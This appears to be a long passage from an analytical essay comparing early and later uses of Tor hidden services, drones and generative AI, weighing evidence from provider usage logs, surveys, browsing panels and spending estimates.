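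Moore and Rid (2016) argued in *Cryptopolitik and the Darknet* that hidden services may do more harm than good. Motherboard described their method in *Study Claims Dark Web Sites Are Most Commonly Used for Crime*. Over five weeks, a program followed links from two darknet search engines and found 5,205 live sites. Moore sorted 600 documents into categories by hand, and software trained on his examples sorted the rest. The software could classify 2,723 of the sites, of which 1,547 (57 per cent) carried illicit material.

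The software set aside pages that were empty or had fewer than 50 words, which presumably explains many of the sites it didn't classify. If the unclassified sites are included in the total, the illicit share falls to 30 per cent. Europol's *IOCATA 2016* (2016), a report on online crime, cites research that found "almost 30%" of hidden services to be illicit, which may well be the same count with a different denominator. Moore also checked 50 of the classified sites and found two mistakes. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as about 14 per cent, but both mistakes were drug-making forums that the software had labelled as social, so correcting such errors would raise the illicit share.

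Any count of hidden services depends on when it is made. Owenson, Cortes and Lewman showed in *The darknet's smaller than we thought* that many hidden services are short-lived, which had made earlier estimates of the darknet's size inaccurate. The Tor Project, which runs the network, listed about 35,000 hidden addresses when Moore and Rid published, though some belonged to chat servers and other services that are not websites.

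A count of sites does not show how many people visit them. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (2020), collected data from the computers through which users enter Tor. On an average day in an average country, about 6.7 per cent of users connected to a hidden service. The rest were presumably visiting the ordinary web. Using a different method, *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement* (Mani, Wilson-Brown and colleagues, 2018) similarly found that about 80 per cent of the sites people reached through Tor appeared on a list of the web's million most popular, and a tenth were on amazon.com.

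Most classified hidden services were illicit, but more than nine in ten Tor users did not visit a hidden service on a given day. Both findings can be true because the first is a share of services and the second is a share of users.

The 6.7 per cent figure does not measure crime directly, because some hidden services are harmless and people can commit fraud or harass others on ordinary websites while using Tor. Andrew Lindner, one of the researchers, defended the measure in Tech4Humanity Lab's *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* on the grounds that most hidden-service traffic goes to socially harmful content. The share was 7.8 per cent in countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as free and 4.8 per cent in those it rates as not free, where more people have reason to use Tor to get around censorship. A survey of American users would therefore have been a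 poor guide to how Iranians used the same software.

Mani and colleagues estimated that Tor had about eight million users a day. If 6.7 per cent of them visited hidden services, that was roughly half a million people. The true number could be quite different, since the percentage is an average across countries, not weighted by their number of users. Some of this use was extremely harmful. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 study that found child sexual abuse material on 206 of 1,171 hidden services, and later measurements in which such sites were the most visited. The small share of Tor users involved is little reassurance about this kind of harm, because it doesn't measure how many children were abused.

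Bitcoin allowed anonymous online payment and Tor allowed websites with no traceable owner, neither of which ordinary alternatives offered. Crime came to dominate these uses, although neither technology began as a criminal project. Drug dealers gained a great deal from them, while buyers of legal goods and publishers of legal websites gained little from switching because they already had credit cards and ordinary web hosts.

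### Drones as targets, cameras and weapons

The armed forces were the first large users of drones, mostly for target practice. Engineers had tried to build pilotless flying bombs during the First World War, but none saw combat. In 1935 Britain introduced the Queen Bee, a radio-controlled biplane for anti-aircraft gunners to shoot at, and built about 400. The American company Radioplane made nearly 15,000 small target drones during the Second World War.

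Reconnaissance came later and grew out of target practice. In the 1960s the United States fitted cameras to a jet-powered target drone, the Firebee, and flew more than 3,400 missions with such aircraft over South-East Asia between 1964 and 1975. The Predator, which first flew in 1994, was also designed for reconnaissance. American engineers armed it with missiles in 2001, and it made its first strike in Afghanistan that October. By 2010 many people thought of drones chiefly as aircraft that fire missiles, though this use had become routine only in the previous decade. An analyst using procurement records from the first thirty years would have correctly predicted that armies would keep buying drones, but not how they would use them.

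### Rice fields, film sets and estate agents

The first large civilian use of drones was in Japanese farming. Rice growers were getting older, and many of their fields were too small or too near houses for a crewed helicopter to spray safely. In 1987 Yamaha brought out the R-50, an unmanned helicopter that could carry about 20 kilograms of pesticide. By the early 2010s Japan had around 2,500 unmanned helicopters, which sprayed roughly a million hectares a year, though that area may include some fields more than once.

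In 2013 the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, an American trade body, made a similar forecast for the United States. It predicted that farming and public safety would make up about 90 per cent of the known potential market for civilian drones, with farming much the larger of the two.

In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI began selling the Phantom, a small four-rotor drone that cost under $1,000 and came ready to fly. It was stable enough to carry a camera and needed hardly any training. From 2014 until general rules took effect in August 2016, most businesses that wanted to fly a drone in the United States needed an individual exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first six, in September 2014, went to film and television production companies, and the agency had granted more than 5,000 by the time the rules changed. The drone industry's trade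 body reviewed the early exemptions and found that aerial photography was the most common purpose, with estate agents' pictures of houses also near the top. Farming, which the trade body had predicted in 2013 would be the largest use, was well behind.

The exemption records show what companies planned to do, not how often they flew. Applicants could list several purposes, and hobbyists didn't need an exemption. Even so, photography's lead fits the argument about set-up costs. An estate agent can use a drone picture the same afternoon, while a farmer has to work out from pictures of a field how to apply fertiliser, and may need different machinery to do it.

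Drone use in farming did grow once manufacturers produced cheaper spraying drones. DJI says about 400,000 agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024, roughly 160 times the Japanese fleet a decade earlier. The forecasters may have been wrong mainly about which uses would come first and which country would lead.

Recreational drones probably outnumber commercial ones in the United States. In mid-2025 the FAA listed a little over 800,000 registrations, and somewhat more than half were commercial. But a business must register every drone separately, while a hobbyist registers once and can then fly any number. In its forecasts, the FAA puts the number of recreational drones well above a million.

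Measured by spending, the armed forces may always have been the largest users of drones. One Global Hawk, the large reconnaissance drone of the US Air Force, cost more than $100 million, enough to buy 100,000 consumer drones at $1,000 each. A reporter in 2016 could have called the main use of drones recreational or military, depending on whether she counted aircraft or spending.

### Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, military use also became enormous by number of drones. Both armies used DJI's camera drones to find targets and direct artillery. They also bought huge quantities of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies using goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. Hobbyists had developed these for racing. Soldiers attached explosives and flew them into vehicles and trenches. The motors, batteries, cameras and control boards were mostly hobbyist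 types, many of them made in China, and a complete drone could cost a few hundred dollars.

Ukraine's defence ministry said that it bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is a plan, and the ministry has wartime reasons to announce large numbers. If accurate, it is more than five times the total number of drone registrations in the United States. The gap would be much smaller in a count of drones in existence on a given day, because a registered drone may last for years and an attack drone usually makes one successful flight at most.

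The effect of drones on the battlefield is clearer. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. This figure does not measure the drones' share of the fighting, and they often depended on artillery and mines to slow or expose their targets.

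The simple threshold model does not predict this return, because in that model an early use loses share as the price falls. The low drone prices that consumers had made possible opened up military uses that had not been worthwhile before. No army would fly a $4 million Predator into a single lorry, but the same attack makes sense with $500 drones even if most of them miss. The war also raised the value of each hit, which increased demand further.

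Whether the first use of drones has come back depends on how broadly one defines that use. Military use was dominant in 1945, accounted for a small fraction of drones in 2016, and probably accounted for a very large fraction of new ones by 2025. Target practice, the specific military use that came first, never regained its place. Someone who studied the exemptions of 2014 to 2016 could have correctly identified the leading civilian uses, but could not have predicted from those records that racing drones would soon become one of the main weapons in a European war.

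## Providers' usage logs: what people do with generative AI

AI providers' logs record what people did with the technology, whereas the American drone exemptions recorded plans. But the shares of use calculated from these logs differ widely. Role-play made up 0.4 per cent of ChatGPT messages in 2024 and 2025. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, it made up about 52 per cent of the text handled in 2025 by open-weight models, which anyone can download.

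### How a log study works

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studies messages from ChatGPT's consumer accounts. Most of the researchers worked for OpenAI. They drew a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, logged-out users, users who gave their age as under 18, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages.

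Sampling one message from each conversation probably undercounts the topics that people discuss at length, because a conversation of fifty messages counts the same as a conversation of two. Length varies a good deal by topic. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses a public collection of chatbot conversations, in which tutoring conversations averaged 3.1 turns and image requests averaged 1.1.

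Next, a program removed names and other identifying details. A classifier (the language model GPT-5 mini with written instructions) then put each message into one of 24 categories, which the researchers combined into seven groups. The classifier also received up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, because a message such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. In the researchers' invented example, the user wants ten more cultural activities to do with teenagers.

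Other companies classify conversations differently. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's logs, a model first wrote a short profile of each user from all their conversations and then classified the conversations one by one. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a tool that groups similar conversations into topics that nobody has to define beforehand.

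The last step is to check the labels against human judgement. To protect privacy, nobody on Chatterji's team read the ChatGPT messages, so they instead compared the classifier with human readers on WildChat, the public collection that the Australian study also used. This check is limited because a method that works on WildChat can fail on a provider's own logs. When Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude's logs, it had them test their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

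Classification errors matter most for small categories. With 1.1 million messages, the margin of sampling error on role-play's 0.4 per cent is only about 0.01 percentage points. But the measured share would also be 0.4 per cent if role-play made up 1 per cent of messages and the classifier recognised two in five of them. If the classifier wrongly labelled one message in 200 as role-play, the measured share would be 0.5 per cent even with no role-play in the sample.

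### What people asked ChatGPT

Three groups of topics accounted for nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT use: practical guidance, seeking information and writing.

| Topic | July 2024 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 29% | 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | 7% |

Tutoring, which is counted under practical guidance, made up a tenth of all messages. About two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text the user supplied. Over the whole period, computer programming made up 4.2 per cent of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent, and games and role-play 0.4 per cent.

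Chatterji and colleagues contrast these results with a 2025 ranking by Zao-Sanders, which put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. Zao-Sanders collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles. People are more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that corrected their grammar, so the logs are much better evidence of what is common. Still, at ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, even 0.4 per cent of messages is about 10 million a day, and 1.9 per cent is about 50 million.

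Work became a smaller part of ChatGPT use even as it grew.

| | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work messages a day | 213 million | 716 million |
| Other messages a day | 238 million | 1,911 million |
| Work share | 47% | 27% |

People who had joined by mid-2024 also moved towards personal use, and their non-work share stayed close to the average for all users, so new users were not the main reason for the change. A forecast based on what these earlier users were doing in 2024 would have been wrong about them a year later.

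The study provides little evidence about the first uses of ChatGPT because its classified messages begin in May 2024, about 18 months after the launch. The user base had also been changing. Among active users whose names suggested a gender, about 80 per cent had typically masculine names in the first few months, compared with 48 per cent by June 2025.

### OpenAI's figures for 2026

OpenAI's running series, *Signals individual data* (2026), covers personal accounts from July 2024 to September 2026. Each month's figures come from a sample of 100,000 messages, according to OpenAI's guide to the data.

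In this series, work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 per cent of ChatGPT requests (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Practical advice now ranks first, with 28.1 per cent. Writing has dropped from 34 to 21 per cent, and coding help is down to 4.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*).

The two sets of figures cannot be combined into one series. The running series shows a large fall in work's share, but placing the new 32.2 per cent after the earlier study's 27 per cent for June 2025 would suggest a recovery. OpenAI may also have revised the series. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information-seeking has risen to about one message in five, a smaller increase than earlier data showed. The direction of the change in work is more certain, because an earlier release, described in *More personal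 ChatGPT use could boost ads* (Axios, 2026), had already shown a steady decline to December 2025.

New features have also changed the mix. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, multimedia rose to 7.8 per cent of messages worldwide and to more than a tenth in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). An earlier image feature had caused a similar jump in April 2025. Nobody could have predicted how popular these features would be from the mix in mid-2024, when multimedia was 2 per cent.

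### Coding on Claude

Coding is a much larger part of what people do with Claude. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on its logs, matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. In February 2026, tasks from computing and mathematical jobs made up 35 per cent of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service (Anthropic, 2026).

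That is far above ChatGPT's 4.2 per cent for programming, though the two categories differ. Chatterji and colleagues compared ChatGPT's figure with an earlier Claude study, which put coding at 33 per cent. They attributed the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude study having counted only conversations that might involve a work task.

Use of Claude.ai became more varied between November 2025 and February 2026.

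| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |
| Work (the remainder) | 46% | 46% |

Work's share of use did not change, while personal use gained the share that coursework lost. Anthropic attributes this partly to winter holidays, when students had less coursework, and partly to an influx of more casual users. The change over three months may therefore be weak evidence of the longer trend.

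The ten most common tasks also made up a smaller share of Claude.ai use because coding was moving to the API, the interface through which other software calls the model. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 per cent on Claude.ai and rose by 14 per cent in the API. Anyone who looked only at the chat logs would have thought people were losing interest in coding with Claude. Over the same six months, the ten most common API tasks rose from 28 to 33 per cent of API traffic.

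Much of the API coding comes from Claude Code, an agent that carries out programming jobs with little supervision. It splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task, so one job can count many times in the API data but only once in the chat data. OpenAI's consumer figures leave out the API and Codex, its coding agent, so they understate how much programming people do with its models.

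Personal questions made up 44 per cent of conversations among Claude's newest users, compared with 38 per cent among people who had signed up a year earlier. Anthropic suggests that early adopters tend to have specialised, valuable uses and that later ones bring a wider range of requests, much as the threshold model would predict. But the earlier group includes only people who stayed, so it leaves out those who tried Claude for personal questions and gave up.

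For the latest edition, published in June 2026, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously instead of for one week at a time. Personal use rose from about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. Questions about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Similar swings could have skewed the Excite search logs of the early web, since each of those samples covered a single day.

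This edition also classifies conversations by what Claude produced. Explanations came first at 17 per cent, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent, while code and technical work made up about a sixth. That is roughly half the share coding had when Anthropic sorted conversations by occupation. The later data include Cowork, a workplace agent, and more coding had probably moved to Claude Code by then, but the change in categories also affects the share. An explanation of why a program crashes would presumably count as an explanation when sorted by output, but as a programmer's task when sorted by occupation.

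### ChatGPT inside organisations

Neither set of ChatGPT figures above includes accounts that employers manage. In their August 2026 study of ChatGPT Enterprise, Chatterji and colleagues classified 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, sent about six months after each organisation adopted the product. In a given week, more than half of active users used it for documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work.

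The study measured both how many people used ChatGPT for a task and how many messages they sent about it. Many workers asked legal, financial and tax questions, but these accounted for few messages. Message counts can understate the importance of such questions, since one wrong answer about a contract could cost a firm more than hundreds of clumsy emails. Employees also have good reason to keep private or forbidden uses off employer-managed accounts, so these logs are poor evidence of how common those uses are.

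### Role-play on OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to more than 300 models through one API. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes over 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word.

About 52 per cent of the tokens on open-weight models were used for role-play, and 15 to 20 per cent for programming. Across all models, including closed-weight ones, programming grew from about 11 per cent of tokens to more than half during 2025.

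The role-play category combines role-playing games, creative dialogue and anything that Google's text classifier marked as adult. Across all models, nearly 60 per cent of role-play tokens were tagged as role-playing games and 15.4 per cent as adult. Open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. If the adult share of role-play was the same on those models, we can roughly estimate how much of OpenRouter's traffic was adult role-play on open-weight models.

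| Use, on open-weight models | Share of open-weight tokens | Share of all OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 52% | about 17% |
| Role-play tagged as adult | about 8% | about 3% |

The figures in the adult row are probably too low. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, which in a role-play app may be little more than a description of the character. It could easily have tagged a session as a game even if the session later became sexual. Open-weight models may also attract more sexual role-play than the average model.

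The sample has other weaknesses. OpenRouter classified only about 0.25 per cent of prompts and responses, and only from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. Aubakirova and colleagues also excluded prompts that fitted no main category from most of their results, which raises the share of every remaining category.

A few large customers may account for much of the role-play. JanitorAI, a site where people chat with fictional characters, is at the top of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, which lists the largest public apps that share their usage figures. The list does not show what share of role-play comes from JanitorAI. Companion apps that run their own models do not appear in OpenRouter's data, and none seems to have published a comparable study of its logs. The popularity of AI companions is therefore much harder to judge than that of ChatGPT.

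### WildChat as an early record

WildChat covers some of the period before the OpenAI study begins. It contains conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free third-party chatbot, starting in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's launch. Users agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

Zhao and colleagues, who compiled WildChat, found that automatic filters flagged about a tenth of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. That is a minority, but well above the share one would guess from OpenAI's categories. People could use the chatbot without an account, which may have attracted those who wanted to stay anonymous. Others may have kept embarrassing requests out of a public collection. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* found that WildChat's users began with more practical tasks and increasingly added personal and reflective conversation. This is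 the opposite of the change one would expect if sex had been the main early use and practical work had followed.

### Why role-play's share varies so much

Part of the gap between 0.4 and 52 per cent comes from what each study counted. A chatbot generally has to reread the conversation before each reply, so a long conversation uses far more tokens than its number of messages suggests. If each exchange of a message and a reply adds L tokens, a conversation of n exchanges uses

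L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1) / 2

Suppose that each exchange adds 300 tokens, an ordinary conversation has four exchanges and a role-play has 20.

| | Ordinary conversation | Role-play | Role-play's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 996 | 4 | 0.4% |
| Exchanges in each | 4 | 20 | 2% |
| Tokens used by each | 3,000 | 63,000 | 8% |

If role-plays ran to 60 exchanges, they would account for about 42 per cent of tokens. Apps often drop the oldest part of a long conversation, which would lower that share, and nobody has published the typical length of a role-play on either service. Coding requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, which also lowers role-play's share. The unit of measurement could explain a large part of the difference, but these figures cannot show how much.

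Comparing models within OpenRouter avoids this problem, since the classifier and the unit are the same for all of them. Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of the tokens that OpenRouter's customers sent through Claude, and role-play made up a very small share. On models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds. People choose different models for different purposes.

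Aubakirova and colleagues plausibly suggest that role-players choose open-weight models because these often have fewer content filters. Price may also matter, since open-weight models are cheaper and role-play is among OpenRouter's low-cost uses. The large companies' rules do not keep role-play off their models. In May 2025, models available only through their makers' own services handled about 70 per cent of OpenRouter's role-play tokens, and by late 2025 they still handled 42 per cent. OpenRouter's data only partly fit the threshold model's prediction that forbidden uses would move to specialist sellers, because much role-play is permitted and programming is also a large part of OpenRouter's traffic.

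Price can also change the recorded mix of uses, because it changes who the users are. Programming often made up over 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic to xAI's models. In late November 2025, when some consumer apps were offering an xAI model free, the shares of role-play and academic work rose noticeably. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute this to an influx of non-developers.

### Uses that the logs miss or hide

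Banned accounts are probably the most important omission from the ChatGPT study. Suppose people send a million messages, of which 20,000 are attempts at fraud, and the provider bans accounts that sent 15,000 of those attempts and nothing else. A study that excludes the banned accounts will find 5,000 fraudulent messages out of 985,000, or 0.5 per cent instead of 2 per cent. Such a study will find less fraud when the provider is better at catching it. Providers' reports on detected abuse cover some of these accounts.

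Providers may also withhold details of misuse. When Anthropic shared its results with the three outside groups, it altered or removed categories that described how users had got around its safeguards. These changes affected less than 5 per cent of categories and conversations in each study, and Anthropic kept most other violations in the results.

Even in a complete log, a use can fall under a harmless category that hides it. None of OpenAI's 24 categories is for sex, fraud, propaganda or weapons. A sexual story would probably count as fiction, a scam email as personal communication and a fake photograph of a politician as image creation. So people may ask for pornography even though it is not among OpenAI's published topics. Pornography is still unlikely to be the main use, because tutoring, editing and looking up facts make up so much of the total.

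Independent researchers can look for hidden uses if people donate whole conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with Chatterji's study, uses donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It applies OpenAI's categories and also uses software to find topics without a preset list. Donors may still withhold anything they would not want a stranger to read.

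Better categories would not reveal intent. A landlord and a fraudster could send the same request for a polite email asking a tenant to pay into a new bank account. Topic labels such as "writing" and "practical guidance" also don't show how much is at stake. In the Anthropic pilot, researchers at Stanford University found that more than half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo.

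Aubakirova and colleagues point out that total use of small open-weight models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell, because people often run them on their own machines. Someone who wants to make illegal images or write malware has an obvious reason to run a model locally too. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can run models on closed networks, which none of these studies covers. The shares that OpenAI, Anthropic and OpenRouter have published therefore don't show whether military use is large or negligible.

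## Surveys, browsing panels and spending on AI

Surveys can reach people missing from any one AI provider's logs, including those who don't use AI. Browsing panels show which other websites people visit around their chats, and spending figures show which uses people, companies and governments will pay for.

### AI compared with the personal computer

The Real-Time Population Survey is a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about AI that closely followed those in a 1984 government survey about computers. They counted years of computer adoption from the release of the IBM PC in 1981, and years of AI adoption from the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

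| | Personal computer, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Years since launch | 3 | 2 |
| Workers who used it for their job | 25% | 27% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 5% | 34% |

AI had spread about as fast as the computer at work and much faster outside work. It had also spread faster than the internet, which about 20 per cent of people used two years after it opened to commercial traffic. Bick and colleagues think cost is a likely reason, because computers were expensive and many AI products are free. That fits what the threshold model implies about free products.

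The comparison is inexact because the 1984 survey asked about computers at home, while the AI question covers use on a phone anywhere. The launch dates are also debatable, and Bick and colleagues chose them partly by asking ChatGPT. Three popular computers went on sale in 1977, so counting from that year would make the computer's spread look slower.

People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. The Pew Research Center, which recruits people by postal address, found that 27 per cent of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT in February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29 per cent later that year.

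The 2026 published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* raises the share of adults using AI in late 2024 to 45 per cent, from about 40 per cent in the working paper, and reports that AI has spread faster at work than the computer did. The latest figures come from Bick, Blandin and Deming's quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, *Adoption Rate for Work* and *Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

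| | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI at all | 51.9% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for work | 35.1% | 45.2% |
| Adults who use it outside work | 45.9% | 54.8% |

Private use is more common than work use in both the survey and ChatGPT's logs. In the survey, the share of people using AI for work rose by 10 percentage points in a year, slightly more than the share using it privately, but work's share of ChatGPT requests has been falling. Both can be true because new work users may send few messages, and much of the new work use may be on employer-managed accounts, which aren't included in OpenAI's consumer logs.

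### What Europeans use AI for

In 2025, 32.7 per cent of people aged 16 to 74 told Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, that they had used generative AI in the previous three months. One person can use it for several purposes, so the groups counted under each purpose overlap.

| Purpose | Share of all people | Share of AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 25.1% | 77% |
| Work | 15.1% | 46% |
| Formal education | 9.4% | 29% |

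Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025) gives the last figure as 9.4 per cent "of users", which understates education's share of users by two-thirds. The share is much higher among the young. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* reports that 62 per cent of those aged 16 to 24 use AI for school or university, apparently counting only AI users in that age group.

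These figures support the general finding from the logs that people use AI for ordinary private purposes, work and study. They don't show how much of the private use is sexual, because the "personal" category includes everything from recipes to pornography.

Eurostat's data also help show how unusual the early users are. In *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, Watanabe (2026) matched AI use in each of 16 European countries with the year when a similar share of its people used the internet. In Spain, for example, 38 per cent of people used AI in 2025 and 37 per cent used the internet in 2003.

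| Spain | Internet, 2003 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low level of education | 15% | 20% |
| People with a high level of education | 71% | 51% |

Across the 16 countries, the median gap between the two groups was 56 percentage points for the internet and 29 for AI. Early AI users may therefore be more representative of later users than early internet users were. The evidence is limited because the matching excluded most countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden. The result is also weaker when Watanabe uses the ratio of the two groups' rates instead of the difference.

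### Where surveys and logs disagree

Surveys and logs agree much less about which work tasks people use AI for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation in the government's O*NET database and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. They then compared each task's share of AI use with its share in three companies' logs.

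The survey did not agree closely with the companies' data. Its correlation was 0.11 with OpenAI's data, 0.34 with Anthropic's and 0.10 with Microsoft's, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would be no relationship. The highest correlation between any two companies' data was also low, at 0.38.

Some disagreement is inevitable because the survey counts people and the logs count chats. In Bick and colleagues' notation, the number of chats about a task is

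C = ω × a × n

where ω is how much of the economy's work the task makes up, a is the share of that work for which people use AI, and n is the number of chats each instance takes. Suppose 500 workers write reports and 20 per cent of them use AI, sending one request each. Another 50 write software, and 60 per cent of them use AI, sending 20 requests each. Programmers are 30 of the 130 AI users, or 23 per cent, but they send 600 of the 700 requests, or 86 per cent.

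Classification causes much of the remaining disagreement. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1 per cent of use in OpenAI's data and 0.1 per cent in the survey. A classifier can label a request to improve some paragraphs as editing even when the user is a lawyer preparing a case, because the request doesn't include that context. The survey undercounts editing because only 2.4 per cent of workers have occupations for which O*NET lists it, so hardly anyone could choose it. Neither figure is a good estimate of how much editing people do with AI.

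The sources agree more closely on simpler categories. When earlier rounds of the survey asked about basic activities, writing came first, as it did among work uses in OpenAI's logs. Programming looks smaller in a survey of people because few workers are programmers, even though many programmers use AI. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) found that 63 per cent of workers in computing and mathematics used AI for their jobs, compared with 19 per cent in personal services.

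As with Gallup's figures for American workers, the share of Korean workers who use generative AI depends on who counts as a user. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025 and found that 63.5 per cent had ever used it, 51.8 per cent had ever used it for work, and 37.4 per cent had done so in the previous week.

People may misreport their use as well. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note on conflicting American surveys, compares an adoption rate of 18 per cent for firms with 41 per cent for workers. TechInformed reports that one of the Fed's possible explanations is that respondents give answers they think will look good. This could raise or lower the figures, since some workers want to seem up to date and others don't want their employer to know they use AI.

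### What households did around their chats

A browsing panel records what people do online, so it does not rely on what they admit. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from Comscore, a measurement company that offers households incentives to install tracking software on their computers. The data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024 and show which pages they visited, when and for how long.

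By the end of 2024, 16.3 per cent of households had visited ChatGPT on a tracked computer, up from 9.3 per cent a year earlier. That is about half the rate of private AI use in the American survey, but the panel excludes phones and this measure covers only ChatGPT. ChatGPT accounted for 0.4 per cent of browsing time.

The researchers could not read the chats, so they inferred each chat's purpose from the websites people visited within 30 minutes of it. They had a language model label about 160,000 websites as productive, leisure or mixed, and compared users' browsing with that of similar households that never used ChatGPT. People mostly used ChatGPT around productive activities such as education, job searches and looking up information. This finding supports the logs and does not rely on data from an AI company. The evidence is indirect, because someone who went from a homework site to a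 romantic role-play would appear to be using ChatGPT for education.

Blank and colleagues also estimated how ChatGPT changed people's browsing. A simple comparison could mislead, because someone who loses a job might start using ChatGPT and searching job sites at the same time. They therefore used each household's browsing in 2021 to measure its "exposure", meaning the share of time it spent on sites whose activities ChatGPT could mostly perform or assist. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of exposure raised the chance of using ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by 2.9 log points. If all the extra leisure came from the extra ChatGPT users, the effect on each was

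0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5

or about 150 log points, which means that leisure browsing became roughly four and a half times as long. Time on productive sites did not change. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks quicker and that people spent the time they saved on entertainment.

The size of this effect is hard to believe because exposed households were probably also more likely to use ChatGPT on their phones or to try other chatbots. The panel's measure of adoption misses those users, which makes the estimate's denominator too small and the estimated effect too large. The direction of the effect is more credible, and it means that a rise in leisure browsing after people adopt AI is poor evidence that they use AI itself for leisure.

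### Subscriptions and coding tools

The largest developers earn revenue in different ways. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that consumer subscriptions brought in about 70 per cent of OpenAI's annual recurring revenue of roughly $13 billion, although only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, through the API and workplace subscriptions. In February 2026 it reported annualised revenue of $14 billion, including more than $2.5 billion, or about 18 per cent, from Claude Code. This percentage understates coding's share of Anthropic's revenue, because companies that sell other coding tools also pay to use Claude through the API.

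The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, including $4 billion on coding tools. It separately estimated consumer spending at about $12 billion a year.

| Total | Amount | Coding tools' share |
|---|---|---|
| Business AI tools for particular departments | $7.3 billion | 55% |
| All business AI applications | $19 billion | 21% |
| All business spending on generative AI | $37 billion | 11% |
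| Business and consumer spending | $49 billion | 8% |

Even the lowest of these shares is about twice programming's 4.2 per cent of ChatGPT messages. The true share is probably higher than 8 per cent, because the $49 billion counts some money twice, once when a customer pays for a coding tool and again when the tool's maker pays for the model behind it. Menlo has a financial interest in its estimates because it is an investor in Anthropic, which sells heavily to programmers. AI revenue has grown very quickly since 2025, so the shares may have changed.

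### Companion apps and sexual services

The market research firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that AI companion apps would earn about $120 million that year. That is 1 per cent of Menlo's figure for consumer spending and about 0.2 per cent of the $49 billion total. Appfigures tracks purchases through the Apple and Google app stores, so its estimate leaves out services that charge on their own websites. Many sexual chat services probably charge this way, since the app stores restrict explicit material.

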